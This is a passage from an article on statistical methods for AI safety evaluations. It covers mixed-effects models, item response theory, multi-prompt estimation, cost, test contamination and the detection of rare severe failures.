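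They tested 22 language models on three benchmarks. The mixed-effects models gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did, but required more assumptions. The mixed-effects models also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The language models averaged about 83% on both a table-reading task and a task on spotting logical fallacies, but their answers to any given question were more consistent on the table-reading task.

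Generalized accuracy, as defined, covers new questions but not new wordings. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, does not mention prompt templates, but the same distinction applies to them, and an analyst can add wording and model×wording terms to the equation.

*HiBayES*, a software package from the UK AI Security Institute, fits similar models by Bayesian methods, updating a prior distribution for each quantity with the data. It shares information across related groups, which helps when an evaluation has fewer than 20 results per group. Luettgau and colleagues list prompts among the sources of variation it can handle, but their three worked examples vary the subject area, the model and the amount of reasoning, not the prompt.

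Anyone who adapts those examples should check the priors. Several of them put about 95% of the prior weight for the standard deviation between groups below 0.2 in log-odds. The consumer group's interaction of 2.1 points, at an average rate of 12%, is also about 0.2 in log-odds. With few wordings, such a prior would pull the estimated interaction towards zero.

Luettgau and colleagues also call a comparison inconclusive if the two models' intervals partly overlap, and call the models equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. Neither rule is reliable, so the analyst should calculate the difference directly. The consumer group's separate intervals would be about 5.7% to 9.5% for A and 8.9% to 12.7% for B. These overlap, but the interval for the difference excludes zero because the effects that A and B share cancel out. A model with very noisy scores can also have an interval wide enough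 to contain another model's, even if the two models are not equivalent.

*Item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, can reduce the number of requests. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to 192 models. Each item has a difficulty and a discrimination, which measures how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones:

log-odds of a safe response = discrimination × (model's ability − difficulty).

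An adaptive test picks the most informative item for the current estimate of the model's ability, then updates the estimate after each response. About ten items chosen this way predicted the full scores on HarmBench and two other benchmarks with 18–34% less error than ten random items. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that adaptive testing works on varied safety benchmarks.

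These savings would let an evaluator test more wordings. Ten items under each of 20 wordings would take 200 responses, fewer than one run through the 296 HarmBench items in the study. But Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected one response per model and item at temperature zero, so they couldn't measure how difficulty changes with the wording. An evaluator would first have to calibrate the items under several wordings. The short tests ranked models well (a rank correlation of 0.92 to 0.94), but the models ranged from very small to very large, so this is little evidence that the tests can rank models with similar scores.

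*Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduces PromptEval, a method for estimating scores across many prompt templates without testing every template on every question. It tests each template on a few questions, spreading the tests about evenly across templates and questions. In its basic form, the method treats the log-odds of a correct answer as the template's effect minus the question's difficulty. It uses this formula to predict the missing results, then combines them with the observed ones to estimate each template's score. On MMLU, PromptEval estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates using as many queries as two ordinary runs of the benchmark.

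They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5% quantile as a poor result for an inexperienced user. For unsafe compliance, higher rates are worse, so the 95% quantile is the more worrying result.

The method fits one model at a time. To estimate the interaction, an evaluator has to run it on each model with the same templates and subtract one model's scores from another's on each template, rather than rely on the spreads alone.

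*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) introduces a successor that estimates the spread directly and ignores which questions each template received. With 300 responses on MMLU, its average error was 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for the basic version of the older method. A version that also used information about the text of the prompts did better on some tests. Even an error of 3.7 points is larger than the consumer group's whole interaction, so 300 responses are too few to compare models with similar scores.

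### Cost

A test with one wording would have taken 3,000 responses, whereas the consumer group's main test took 12,000 and its pilot took 3,600. An evaluator who can't collect that many can skip the pilot and divide the same 1,000 requests among 20 wordings. The extra work is then writing and checking the prompts. Most of the benefit comes from the first few wordings, as Messing's cost projections also suggest.

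The objection is stronger for tests of agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars. But those may be the tests that most need several wordings. According to Epoch AI, the prompt usually matters little for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond but can matter a lot in complex agentic tests. Even with 30 tasks, the evaluator can assign each task one of several equivalent instructions and use the same assignments for every model.

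### Prompts that are not a random sample

The group's 20 wordings are not a random sample of all the system prompts in use, and benchmark questions are not randomly sampled either. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) points out that the right mix of questions depends on the use case, and finds that accounting for similarities between questions can change rankings.

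Wordings by the same writer may be similar too. If the model-by-prompt effects of one writer's wordings have a correlation of 0.3, the group's 20 wordings provide only about as much information as 10 independent ones, and its intervals are too narrow. The group can check for similarity by comparing the writers. If A leads B by 3.5 points on the wordings that people wrote and by 2.8 on those from language models, the source makes little difference. If the lead had reversed, the group should have reported the two sets separately. Publishing the full table also lets a company give more weight to the wordings closest to its own.

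### Models trained on the published prompts

Once the group publishes its prompts, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and the next ranking could reflect which models were trained on them. Keeping all the prompts secret would prevent this, but readers could not check whether the wordings were equivalent.

A compromise is to publish the rules and half the wordings, then replace the published half before the next test. The old wordings are still useful as a check. If one model's rate differs between the old and new wordings much more than the other models' rates do, that model may have learned the old wordings, or it may respond differently to the new ones for another reason.

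The requests need similar protection. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

### Rare and severe failures

An average over wordings can hide a rare but very serious failure. The Princeton researchers therefore want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures are, since a system that fails rarely but catastrophically may be less acceptable than one that fails often but harmlessly. The consumer group could grade each harmful response for severity and publish the counts for each wording, along with the share of requests that fail under at least one wording (the union).

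But its sample is too small to rule such failures out. If none of a model's 4,000 responses is severely harmful, the true rate could still be about 0.075%, or 75 per 100,000 requests, assuming the responses are independent. If only one wording in 50 triggers severe failures, there is a 67% chance that the 20 wordings include none that do. Finding such wordings takes a deliberate search with its own budget, using prompts that the group rightly excluded from its average.
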